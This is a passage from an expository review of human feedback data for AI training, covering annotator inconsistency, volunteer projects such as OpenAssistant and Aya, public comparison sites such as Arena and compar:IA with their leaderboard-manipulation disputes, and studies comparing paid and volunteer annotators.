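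Instability would matter less if it averaged out. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it doesn't, using a measure they call the inconsistency ratio. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm,

ratio = (variance of the annotator's scores within the theme) / (variance expected in random groups of the same annotator's scores)

The researchers read a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to rate things as harmless.

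But the ratio compares scores for different requests, so careful distinctions can look like instability. Suppose a theme contains five requests of steadily increasing harm. One annotator scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and would give the same scores next week. If this person's scores are as spread out in every theme, the ratio is about 1. Another annotator gives all five requests 95 or more and saves low scores for harmless themes. This annotator's ratio is close to 0, because scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary. Dividing by each person's own spread doesn't fix this. The discriminating annotator still looks random while the strict one looks consistent, so some of the correlation with harshness may come from the measure itself.

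The same doubt applies to the paper's claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The researchers simulated panels of five people and counted a score above 50 as "harmful". Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of 150 requests (11%), and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Only the first figure measures the effect of filtering, but the published percentage appears to be the sum of both (28 of 150). Drawing panels from the stricter half of a population would probably change some verdicts whether or not the other half had real preferences.

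### Carelessness and better noise models

Inattention is a simpler explanation for many of these scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies remain among people who passed attention checks, and that they vary with content and wording. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues hid three attention checks among the requests and excluded the eight people who failed any of them. The remaining participants rated clearly harmful requests 92 on average and clearly harmless ones 7. These results rule out people who never read the requests, but not occasional lapses. Someone who doesn't pay attention to a tenth of the items will still pass all three checks at least 73% of the time (0.9³).

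Ghafouri and colleagues have two replies to the objection that existing noise models can handle the problem, for instance by estimating each annotator's reliability (the β in the extended Bradley–Terry model). One is that the instability leans in one direction, but this depends on the inconsistency ratio. The better reply is that the four types need different remedies. A low β gives the same small weight to an annotator who had no view and to one whose view changed with the wording, though a clearer question would help only the second.

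PluriHarms also contains evidence that many ratings reflect something lasting. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 requests, it predicted that person's other 50 scores with an average error of about 20 points. The error was about 25 points when the examples used the group's average scores instead. If ratings recorded no settled preference at all, a person's past scores would not help predict the rest. Some of the improvement may come only from learning how strict each person is, but strictness is also a stable trait.

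Ghafouri and colleagues haven't shown that their diagnostics improve a reward model, and they call this an open question. Evidence of an improvement would be the result that matters most to developers.

### Studies that asked the same people again

Several recent studies deliberately repeated their questions and found that consistency depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one specialist analysed the grammar of medieval Latin documents in which the same phrases recur. When the specialist analysed a repeated phrase weeks or months later, the two analyses matched 99% to 100% of the time, though formulaic phrases are the easiest to analyse consistently.

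Interpretation is less stable. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but chose different labels in every myth. The new labels followed much the same sequence as the old ones, shifted by a step, so the changes weren't random. A reading can therefore be fairly orderly even when few of its labels are repeated.

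*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) had two annotators score 250 texts again for how subjective they were. Each annotator's new scores correlated only moderately with their own old ones, and less strongly than the two annotators' new scores correlated with each other (0.68). This is hard to explain if each annotator had a fixed perspective. They may have converged on a better understanding of the task. Some convergence was likely anyway, because many of the texts were chosen for large first-round disagreements, and unusually large gaps tend to shrink on a second measurement.

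In the largest of these studies, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two invented patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 participants who passed every attention check and completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Each session included the same six choices twice, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and did so more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

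Twenty percent is more instability than it sounds, because each choice came up six to ten times, and someone answering by coin toss would depart from their own most frequent answer only about 34% to 38% of the time. Participants were roughly halfway between perfect consistency and coin-tossing on the hardest choices, and much closer to perfect consistency on the easiest.

This instability also affected models trained on the choices. When Keswani and colleagues trained a small network on each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. They couldn't tell from the choices why people had changed. Some participants relied on fewer details as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what they cared about, or because they were tired.

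*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 530 of the original PRISM participants after almost two years. When shown the statements they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since it's easy to endorse one's own general principles.

The participants also talked to four unlabelled models, scored them and ranked them. The highest-scoring model also ranked first in 69% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. In the other 31%, a participant's scores and ranking produced different winners, though both were based on the same conversations. Ties and near-ties may explain some of these mismatches, but Slovic's account would also predict them.

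The 2023 PRISM ratings were still useful for training. After reading one reply from each model, participants chose the standard version of Llama 3.1 8B 22% of the time, a version trained on everyone's 2023 ratings 28.5% of the time, and a version also adapted to their own 2023 ratings 31.8% of the time. Training on the ratings should not have helped if most of them carried no information about preferences, although much of the second version's advantage came from its longer answers. The extra gain from personal ratings was small, perhaps because people mostly share the same tastes or because each person's ratings are too unstable to teach a model much.

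### Having several people rate each answer twice

Ratings from several people show how much scores vary, and repeated ratings from one person show how steady that person is. Telling the three views apart takes both, so several people should rate each answer, and each of them should do so twice. Each score then has three parts:

score = shared judgement of the answer + the person's lasting difference from it + change from one occasion to the next

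Suppose four people score two answers, A and B, on two occasions.

| Answer | Round | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| A | Second | 20 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| B | First | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| B | Second | 40 | 80 | 20 | 60 |

The first round is the same for both answers, and an ordinary dataset would contain only that round. The average is 50 in every row. The variance, which is the average squared distance from 50, is (30² + 10² + 10² + 30²) / 4 = 500.

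To find how much of this variance comes from lasting differences between people, multiply each person's distance from 50 in the first round by their distance in the second, then take the average. For answer A, this gives

[(−30)(−30) + (−10)(−10) + (10)(30) + (30)(10)] / 4 = 400

So 400 of the 500, or 80%, is lasting difference, and the other 100 is instability within people. For answer B, the calculation is

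[(−30)(−10) + (−10)(30) + (10)(−30) + (30)(10)] / 4 = 0

All the variation in B's scores is instability. (With so few people, a statistician would divide by three rather than four, but the shares would be the same.) A perspectivist would be right to keep the individual scores for A, but B's scores contain no lasting difference between people to preserve.

Answer B could still fit either of the other two views, because careless measurements of a shared judgement are also unstable. Comparing the average scores of several answers, with many more than four people, can separate these possibilities. If B averages about 50 in both rounds and another answer averages about 25 in both, people share a judgement that their individual scores capture badly, and collecting more ratings will help. If the averages are close together and change order between rounds, there may be no shared judgement to recover.

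| View that fits | Lasting differences between people | Instability within a person | Gaps between answers' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Small | Large | Recur in the second round |
| Real difference | Large | Small | May be large or small |
| No settled preference | Small | Large | Don't recur |

Real data will mix all three, and a few additions to the study help tell them apart. Including clear-cut items shows whether an annotator whose ratings change is careless everywhere or only unsure about some topics. Rewording some items for the second round shows whether a preference depends on phrasing. The interval between rounds also matters, because people may remember their scores after an hour and may have changed their minds after a year.

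Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project in which five annotators rate 2,000 items each. But only one annotator rates each of the 10,000 items, so the repeats would measure how much each annotator's ratings change, not how much annotators differ from one another. To measure both, the repeated items would need to go to several annotators.

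*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) comes close to the full design. Its annotators labelled techniques of social influence in texts, then relabelled some of the same texts after a long stretch of further work. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.32 between different people and averaged 0.44 between each person's earlier and later labels. Alpha isn't exactly a share of variance, but it is close enough to estimate that roughly 32% of the variation reflects shared judgement, 12% reflects lasting differences between people, and 56% is instability. Some of that instability is probably learning, since the annotators gained experience between the two rounds. The same calculation attributes about 12% of the variation among experts to lasting differences and 49% to instability, compared with 11% and 61% among non-experts.

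## Volunteers as annotators: OpenAssistant, Aya and public comparison sites

Researchers need the individual ratings behind a dataset to tell error, real differences and unsettled preferences apart. The companies that hold the most ratings rarely publish them. *The future of open human feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public pool of feedback, using methods that have worked in open-source software, citizen science and peer production, the kind of joint work that built Wikipedia. People would give feedback to specialised models that they use themselves. Improvements in these models would give them a reason to keep contributing, and their feedback would also support the general pool.

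One argument for open feedback is that it lets more groups do research, since a university group without its own annotators can study only the data that others release. Open projects can also reach people whom commercial vendors have little reason to hire, such as speakers of languages with few paying customers. They also make researchers less dependent on a few companies. Researchers lost one source of annotators when Amazon closed Mechanical Turk after two decades.

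A project can't order volunteers to do dull work or withhold pay when they do it badly. It has to offer them something else, such as recognition or free access to models.

### One reply's path through OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant was a 2023 project to give everyone the kind of data that companies use to train assistants such as ChatGPT. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers took part. The dataset contains 161,443 messages, all but 8,576 of them written by people, and 461,292 quality ratings.

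The project's website stored conversations as trees, in which a question could have several replies and each reply could lead to a new question. Volunteers did one small task at a time, so even a ten-minute visit produced something useful.

Suppose a question asks whether two common medicines are safe to take together. A volunteer who chooses to reply as the assistant sees the question and writes an answer. The guidelines tell volunteers to check facts against credible sources, warn about the risks of medical advice, be concise and never paste text from ChatGPT. (The form also has a progress bar to encourage longer replies, which works against the advice to be concise.)

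Three other volunteers then review the reply. They mark whether it is spam or breaks a rule, for instance by including hate speech or somebody's personal details, and they can score its quality. The published settings give an acceptance threshold of 0.6. If this refers to the share of favourable reviews, a reply needs at least two out of three.

Next, three people rank the reply against competing replies. They are told to put accuracy and helpfulness first, and to rank an admission of not knowing the answer below a correct reply but above a wrong one. This is a firmer rule than OpenAI's annotators had for the wedding-dress summaries.

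The last step is to merge the three rankings. If there are only two replies, this amounts to a majority vote. For three or more, OpenAssistant used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987:

1. For every pair of replies, count how many people preferred each one.
2. Sort the winning results from the most lopsided to the closest.
3. Accept the results in that order, but skip any that would create a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.
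4. Read the final order from the accepted results.

If two people rank A over B over C, and one ranks B over A over C, the counts are:

| Pair | Result | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | A wins 3–0 | Yes |
| B and C | B wins 3–0 | Yes |
| A and B | A wins 2–1 | Yes |

There is no circle, so the final order is A, B, C.

The three rankings form a circle if they are A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Each reply then wins one comparison 2–1 and loses the other 2–1. The method accepts two of the three results and skips the last. Because all three are equally strong, the winner depends on which two the software happens to take first. More rankings per question would make such exact ties rarer.

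Ranked pairs follows direct majorities more closely than a pooled Bradley–Terry model does. In the earlier example of annotators split 55 to 45, Bradley–Terry put B first, while ranked pairs would put A first, because most annotators preferred A to each of the other answers. But the merged order doesn't record how close each contest was. OpenAssistant trained its reward models on comparisons taken from that order, so a 2–1 win counted as much as a 3–0 win.

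### Points, trolls and pasted text

OpenAssistant rewarded volunteers with points, levels and daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Volunteers earned many of the points for a reply only after others had judged that it wasn't spam and ranked it highly, and they could lose points if others voted it down. A hundred careless replies could therefore earn fewer points than ten good ones.

Volunteer moderators dealt with abuse using the Trollboard, a list that ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. Moderators could review the contributions of the users ranked highest and delete a single message or all of a user's messages.

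To check the moderation, Kilcher and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector on 74,781 messages, of which reviewers and moderators had removed 3,422. The average obscenity rating was about 2.0% for removed messages and 0.6% for the rest. This suggests that the review system caught some offensive text, but it doesn't show whether reviewers caught factual errors. The detector couldn't have replaced the reviewers, because it rated most of the removed messages as harmless.

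Volunteers also chose their own tasks, and so many wanted to write opening questions that the site ran a lottery to decide which questions to continue. Of 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 were still in the lottery when the dataset came out, and 10,968 were complete. A few heavy contributors supplied a large share of the dataset, and Kilcher and colleagues warn that it probably over-represents those contributors' interests and values.

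Some volunteers pasted in answers from ChatGPT. The project banned those it caught and deleted their contributions. It also searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but this finds only unedited answers. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some ChatGPT text probably remains.

The benefits for models were uneven. The team compared a 30-billion-parameter model trained only on example answers with one that had also gone through RLHF. In a contest judged by an AI, the RLHF version was rated 1,068 and the other 979, which implies that the RLHF version would win about 63% of the time. It also scored slightly higher on a set of language-understanding tests (68.5 against 68.0), but it was no better on OpenAI's general tests (0.51 against 0.52) and worse at programming (0.15 against 0.20). Because the team compared only one pair of models, the smaller differences may be due to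 chance.

Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the rankings were partly responsible. OpenAI's annotators had ranked answers written by an early version of InstructGPT, while OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked answers written by people. A reward model trained on rankings of human answers can learn to tell a careful reply from a hasty one. During reinforcement learning, however, it has to compare fluent answers from a single language model, whose typical fault may be an invented fact. The explanation is plausible, but the team had not yet tested it by collecting rankings of its own model's answers.

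### Aya's example answers

Aya was a year-long project led by the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Dataset*, report 2,997 registered users in 119 countries and 204,114 examples, each with a prompt and an answer.

Its three tasks followed a method called find-fix-verify. Some contributors wrote a new prompt and answer in their own language, ideally about its culture, history or region. Others rated an existing example and edited the prompt, the answer or both. In the third task, contributors gave feedback on the quality of other people's work, so a second person could check an edit.

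Each of these peer ratings covers a single example, so they are not preference data in the usual sense. Aya examples are useful for the first stage of training an assistant, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, but they can't be used to train an ordinary reward model because they include no rejected answers. A developer could treat each edited answer as preferred to its original, but this would assume that every edit was an improvement.

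Aya also awarded points differently from OpenAssistant. Contributors earned two points for a new example and up to three for reworking an existing one: one each for rating it, editing the prompt and editing the answer. This basic scheme gave the same points for an edit whether or not it was useful.

Contributors initially needed an account on Discord, a chat service that is unavailable or little used in some countries, so the team added Google accounts as an alternative. The site also worked on phones, which 46% of users relied on. The team left out some planned languages that drew too few contributions and added Wolof, which wasn't on the original list, because its speakers contributed enough.

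### Votes in return for free models

Comparison sites require much less work from each person. On Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, a visitor types a question, reads two answers from unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Visitors can use models for free that might otherwise cost money, while Arena collects comparisons on questions that people wanted to ask.

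France's compar:IA, run by the Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate, works in much the same way. Visitors only have to tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their data. By February 2026 it had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. *compar:IA* presents these as spontaneous public engagement, since participants receive no pay, rankings or badges. But it also expects more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 through PIX, a national digital-skills platform. Many of them will vote as part of a course.

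Both sites turn votes into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model. They fit a score to each model and then convert it to a more familiar scale. compar:IA's researchers use

rating = 1000 + 400 × score / ln 10

A model with a 400-point lead over another should win 91% of their contests, a 100-point lead 64%, and a 10-point lead 51.4%. Two models that have never been paired can still receive comparable ratings if they have been paired with some of the same opponents.

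The conversations and votes can also become training data. compar:IA publishes its data openly, apart from the roughly 5% of conversations that its software flags for personal information. However, the terms for commercial models, and for some open-weight ones (models that anyone can download), forbid training on their answers. In February 2026, 29 of the site's 104 models were proprietary. If the site paired models evenly at random, about 48% of comparisons would include at least one of them. Researchers can therefore train freely on perhaps half of these votes, though they can study all of them.

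Arena releases only a fraction of its data to the public. Under a policy dated April 30, 2026, Arena also shares conversations with companies when it tests their unreleased models. Companies that host their own models can collect every prompt Arena sends them.

### What visitors reward

Visitors have one advantage over experts because they know why they asked the question. But they often ask because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice a wrong one. The disagreements between expert and crowd panels in *Whose Gold?* are only a rough guide to how arena votes compare with expert judgement, because neither panel's members were judging answers to their own questions.

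Tests with known answers provide another indirect check. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes from compar:IA, where Zilinskas works. They compared the site's ranking of models with rankings from several benchmarks, first without adjusting the votes, then after adjusting for formatting, and finally after also adjusting for length and style of language. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

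| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (broad ability) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

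Ordinary visitors therefore rank models in roughly the same order as tests of science and general ability. This doesn't show that visitors can spot the better answer to a particular hard question, because a strong model may also win votes on easy questions.

Visitors also respond to presentation. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in vocabulary variety with 17% higher odds, after accounting for which models wrote the answers and the other features they measured. In an otherwise even contest, these would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53% and 54%, respectively.

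Small effects like these can still rearrange a ranking when many models have similar scores. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th on raw votes to 1st after the site's own adjustment for style, while Mistral Medium fell from 2nd to 28th.

Adjusting for formatting lowered the ranking's correlation with every benchmark in the table, though by amounts that could be chance. The table therefore doesn't show that the adjusted ranking is the right one. Good models may use bold text because it helps readers find the answer. If so, adjusting for it also removes some real differences in quality. An experiment that showed people the same content in different formats could settle this. Until then, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

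Bold text was associated with 3% higher odds of winning when visitors had continued the conversation before voting, compared with 16% when they voted after one exchange. People who continue may read more carefully. But because visitors decide for themselves whether to continue, those who do may also differ from other voters in other ways or be asking different kinds of questions.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

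A high rank on Arena is good publicity, so companies have a reason to try to influence their rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data covering about 2 million Arena contests. Several of the researchers had also worked on Aya, and many worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's open models less often than commercial ones.

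Their main complaint was about private testing. Arena lets a company enter unreleased models under code names and see how each one scores, but the public leaderboard lists only the models the company releases. The researchers found 27 private entries from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models.

The best of several scores tends to be too high, even if all the entries are equally good. If each score has a random error with standard deviation *s*, the best of two is too high by 0.56*s* on average, the best of ten by 1.54*s*, and the best of 50 by 2.25*s*. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, *s* is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would be about 14 points too high.

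Arena replied with a similar figure, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and added that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found much larger gains in its simulations, between 50 and 100 points. Arena objected that this result depends on how much the simulated variants differ in quality, which the researchers had chosen.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on the real site. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, and a gap of 17 points is unremarkable when each score has a margin of about 20. The test therefore doesn't reveal a flaw in the scoring, but it does show that luck can shift a model by a few places on the leaderboard, and a company with many entries has more chances to be lucky.

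When a company chooses the version of its model that Arena's visitors like best, collecting new votes can remove the effect of luck on the model's score, but not the advantage of having made that choice. Arena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good test should help companies find their best model. That defence is fair only to the extent that visitors' votes measure the general quality of a model's answers rather than their charm.

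Meta's Llama 4 entry gave critics a concrete example. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly downloadable version and changed its policies. In its first response to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena stressed that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. Willison replied that this missed the point, since companies could still try dozens of models and quietly drop the losers.

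The two sides also gave different figures for how much of the data went to open models, mostly because they defined "open" differently. Singh and colleagues estimated that 8.9% went to fully open-source models, and Arena countered that open models received 40.9%. The paper counts open-weight models separately, at 29.7%. Adding the two categories gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

The paper makes a stronger point about individual companies, estimating that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, and that on some days a single model from one of them appeared in up to 34% of contests. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

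Access to Arena's data can help a company's models do well on Arena-like questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena noted that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the same gain might not appear in human votes.

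Arena has since adopted some of the researchers' proposals. It publishes a list of retired models, and since September 2025 it has labelled the score of any model it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. An earlier rule in LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* applied a similar label only when more than ten variants were tested in parallel. Under the April 2026 policy, companies can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw variants. The label addresses scores inflated by luck, but the public still can't see how many attempts came before a successful one.

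Arena is also relying less on votes alone. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that it launched a leaderboard in June 2026 for models that carry out longer tasks as agents. The leaderboard uses signs of success or failure, such as whether people download the resulting files or have to ask again. These signals can be misleading too. One score measured whether a model fixed its mistakes after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed the formula in September.

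### Rigged votes

Visitors can also try to manipulate a ranking directly. The simplest method is to identify which answer came from a favoured model and always vote for it. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain that this is inefficient because Arena had more than 190 models at the time, so each appeared in only about 1% of contests. Earlier work had found that gaining a single place could take over 10,000 votes.

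But the Bradley–Terry model links all the ratings. A vote between two other models changes their ratings, which slightly changes the ratings of every model they have faced. An attacker who can recognise most models from their writing can therefore use almost every vote. Min and colleagues simulated this on about 1.7 million past votes. They found that hundreds of rigged votes could improve a model's rank, and in one demonstration a model rose 15 places. They had warned Arena about the risk in September 2024.

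*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) similarly reports that targeted changes amounting to less than 1% of the data were enough to change which model came first on major language-model leaderboards. Producing a change larger than the margins of error took more effort. Both studies assume an attacker who chooses votes for maximum effect, so they don't show that ordinary carelessness would have the same result.

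Arena has added several defences since Min and colleagues' simulation. In July 2025, it strengthened two filters. One, for heavily repeated prompts, removes about 10% of votes. The other, for conversations in which the visitor tries to find out a model's name, removes less than 4%. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. An attacker who mixes rigged votes with honest ones would be harder to detect.

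### Checks, concentration and abuse

| | OpenAssistant | Aya | Arena | compar:IA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people contribute | Messages, reviews and rankings | Example answers, edits and ratings | Prompts and votes | Prompts and votes |
| Checks on quality | Three reviews and three rankings, plus moderators | Ratings and edits by other contributors | Automatic filters after the vote | Few checks on voters, by design |
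| Concentration of work | A few people did a large share | Over half of contributions from Asia | Under three votes per user in early 2024 data | Unknown, because the data doesn't identify users |
| Main risk of abuse | Trolling and pasted AI text | Needless edits for points | Selective private testing and rigged votes | Repeat voting by one person |

OpenAssistant and Aya could check contributions directly by having a second volunteer read and judge them. Votes on public comparison sites are harder to check because usually only one visitor sees each pair of answers, and an unusual choice may be sincere. The operator can look for suspicious patterns across one person's votes only if it can recognise that person. compar:IA requires no accounts and publishes no user identifiers, which protects visitors' privacy but prevents outside researchers from telling how many people cast a given set of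 votes.

A few enthusiasts can contribute so much to a dataset like OpenAssistant's that it mostly reflects their own tastes, but researchers can use their long records to check whether each of them is consistent. Arena's votes come from far more people, most of whom vote too rarely for researchers to tell whether their preferences are stable.

The incentives for abuse also differ. Someone who cheated on OpenAssistant or Aya could gain only points, while rising a few places in Arena's rankings can help sell a product. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, a commercial analyst's note, reports that some of the companies Arena ranks also pay it for private evaluations. This gives Arena a financial reason to keep those companies happy, though it isn't evidence that payment affects the rankings.

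Unpaid feedback doesn't by itself provide the independence that supporters of open data want. Singh and colleagues estimate that four companies (OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic) received 62.8% of the data that Arena's visitors produced for free.

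## Hired annotators, volunteers and what makes either work carefully

Volunteers choose what to do and when to stop, so OpenAssistant ended up with far more opening questions than it could use. A developer who needs 5,000 comparisons of answers about tax law by the end of the month usually has to hire people, and may then worry that people working for money won't work carefully.

### Why developers hire people

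Hiring annotators lets a developer set quotas and assign the dull tasks, which aren't always the hard ones. Many OpenAssistant volunteers told Kilcher and colleagues that they most enjoyed replying as the assistant, which took the most effort but covered a wide range of topics. It would probably be harder to find volunteers to compare hundreds of near-identical customer-service replies.

An employer can also insist on training. Singh and colleagues report that one Aya volunteer made 3,684 contributions in three languages, equivalent to almost 2% of the published dataset, without understanding the format. The volunteer used part of a text as the prompt and the next part as the answer, with no instruction to continue the passage. An employer who checked the first 20 examples could have prevented most of this. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of the field, describes a study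 of tasks that needed initial training. Paying people while they learned improved the quality of their work and increased the share who stayed, even when their pay fell afterwards.

Payment is often the only way to recruit experts, such as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, and it also brings in ordinary workers quickly. *Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science* (Gandhi, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which the environmental non-profit Healthy Gulf asked people to look for signs of damage or restoration in aerial photographs of Louisiana's wetlands. For one set of photographs, the project recruited 433 Mechanical Turk workers in a month and took about half a year to attract 379 volunteers, most of whom came in the first three months. The paid labels cost just over a cent each.

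### How pay might reduce care

The main argument against relying on pay comes from psychology. In a 1973 experiment, researchers promised a reward to some preschool children who already liked drawing. Once the reward was gone, these children spent less of their free time drawing than children who had received nothing or an unexpected reward. The drawings they had made for the promised reward were also slightly worse. In *Beyond monetary incentives*, Feyisetan and Simperl (2019) use the term "crowding out" for the general effect, in which people may contribute less when somebody starts paying them for work they did out of interest.

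*Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI training data. It describes a cycle in which platforms split work into tiny, repetitive tasks and pay for speed. Workers lose interest, so platforms raise the rewards and tighten control. Workers then focus on finishing quickly, and some hand the task to a chatbot. The paper recommends using financial rewards sparingly and designing tasks that people would want to do anyway, for instance as games.

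This argument rests on theory and examples, and the examples don't fit annotation very closely. The children in the experiment already liked the activity, while many annotators would never have opened the task without pay. Wikipedia, one of the paper's main examples of good unpaid work, also lets people write about subjects they already know. But hired annotators may still have some interest in the work to lose. *More than fun and money*, based on a survey of 431 Mechanical Turk workers, reports that many of them cared more about enjoyment than money, including freedom in how they worked and variety in the skills they used.

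### Looking for planets

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of pay on a task that volunteers had already done. Volunteers at Planet Hunters, an astronomy project, look at graphs of a star's brightness over about 35 days and mark the small dips that occur when a planet passes in front of the star. The researchers chose 1,000 graphs that volunteers had marked, including 250 with simulated dips, for which the right answers were known.

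They then recruited 356 Mechanical Turk workers and randomly assigned each to be paid by the minute, by the graph or by the mark. None of these rates depended on accuracy. After a pilot, the researchers adjusted the rates so that workers in every group earned about $5 an hour.

In the table, precision is the share of a group's marks that were real dips, and recall is the share of real dips that the group found. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

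| Group | Precision | Recall | F1 | Seconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 65.6% | 51.8% | 0.58 | About 50 |
| Paid 8 cents a minute | 71.3% | 49.7% | 0.59 | 35 |
| Paid 3.3 cents a graph | 66.0% | 45.4% | 0.54 | 21 |
| Paid 2 cents a mark | 63.5% | 48.5% | 0.55 | 28 |

Workers paid by the minute did about as well as the volunteers. Those paid by the graph, the usual method on Mechanical Turk, worked fastest and missed the most dips. Those paid by the mark made about 40% more marks per graph than those paid by the minute, and more of their marks were wrong. They were not necessarily dishonest, because many graphs had ambiguous dips and they earned more when they saw one.

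All three groups behaved better than a purely selfish worker would have. Workers paid by the minute could have done almost nothing, although the software ended a session after three minutes of inactivity. They were inactive only 15% of the time, compared with about 10% in the other groups.

Slower work also costs more. At these rates, a graph cost about 4.6 cents when workers earned by the minute, 40% more than the 3.3 cents for piecework. A developer could instead spend the difference on extra annotators, which would help with random mistakes, but less with faint dips that everyone misses when they hurry.

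The comparison between kinds of pay is sound because the researchers assigned workers at random. The comparison with volunteers is less reliable because they included keen amateur astronomers and used a different interface with extra questions, which may explain some of their extra time. Volunteers' accuracy fell less as the graphs got harder. More of their marks were wrong on the easiest graphs than among workers paid by the minute or by the graph, but fewer were wrong on the hardest graphs than among workers paid by the graph or by the mark.

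### Wetlands and professors

Two later comparisons favoured volunteers more strongly. In the Healthy Gulf project, Gandhi and colleagues compared the majority votes of volunteers and paid workers with the majority view of the organisation's experts. On photographs from 2016, volunteers matched the experts 89.6% of the time, while paid workers matched them 70.4% of the time. Answering "no" to every question would have scored 67.1%, so the paid labels added very little. Volunteers had cast about nine times as many votes per image, but they still scored 86.5% when the researchers randomly sampled their votes to match the number cast by workers.

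Piecework can't explain this result, because the project paid each worker a flat $1.30 to label as many or as few images as they liked. A worker who cared only about money could have labelled one image and left, but the published vote counts imply that workers labelled about 80 each on average. Workers' lack of interest or knowledge is a likelier explanation, since the project had recruited many of its volunteers through environmental and citizen-science groups.

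For the photographs from 2008, the experts judged only the images on which the two groups disagreed, and they sided with the volunteers 74.6% of the time. This is weaker evidence for the volunteers than it seems, because answering "no" every time would have been right on 75.9% of those images. Gandhi and colleagues also warn that they analysed the data after the project had finished. The two groups worked at different times, and the website changed during the project.

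In *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions* (2025), Wallace, Massachi and colleagues compared hired workers with ordinary visitors who used the same website during the same six weeks in 2023. The site, Drafty, is a public spreadsheet of computer-science professors that anyone can edit. The researchers hired 115 workers through Prolific and checked 340 of their edits by hand, along with 341 by ordinary visitors.

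| Type of edit | Unpaid visitors correct | Paid workers correct |
|---|---|---|
| All edits | 96% | 76% |
| Professor's university | 98% | 98% |
| Research field | 96% | 63% |
| Year of joining the university | 94% | 50% |
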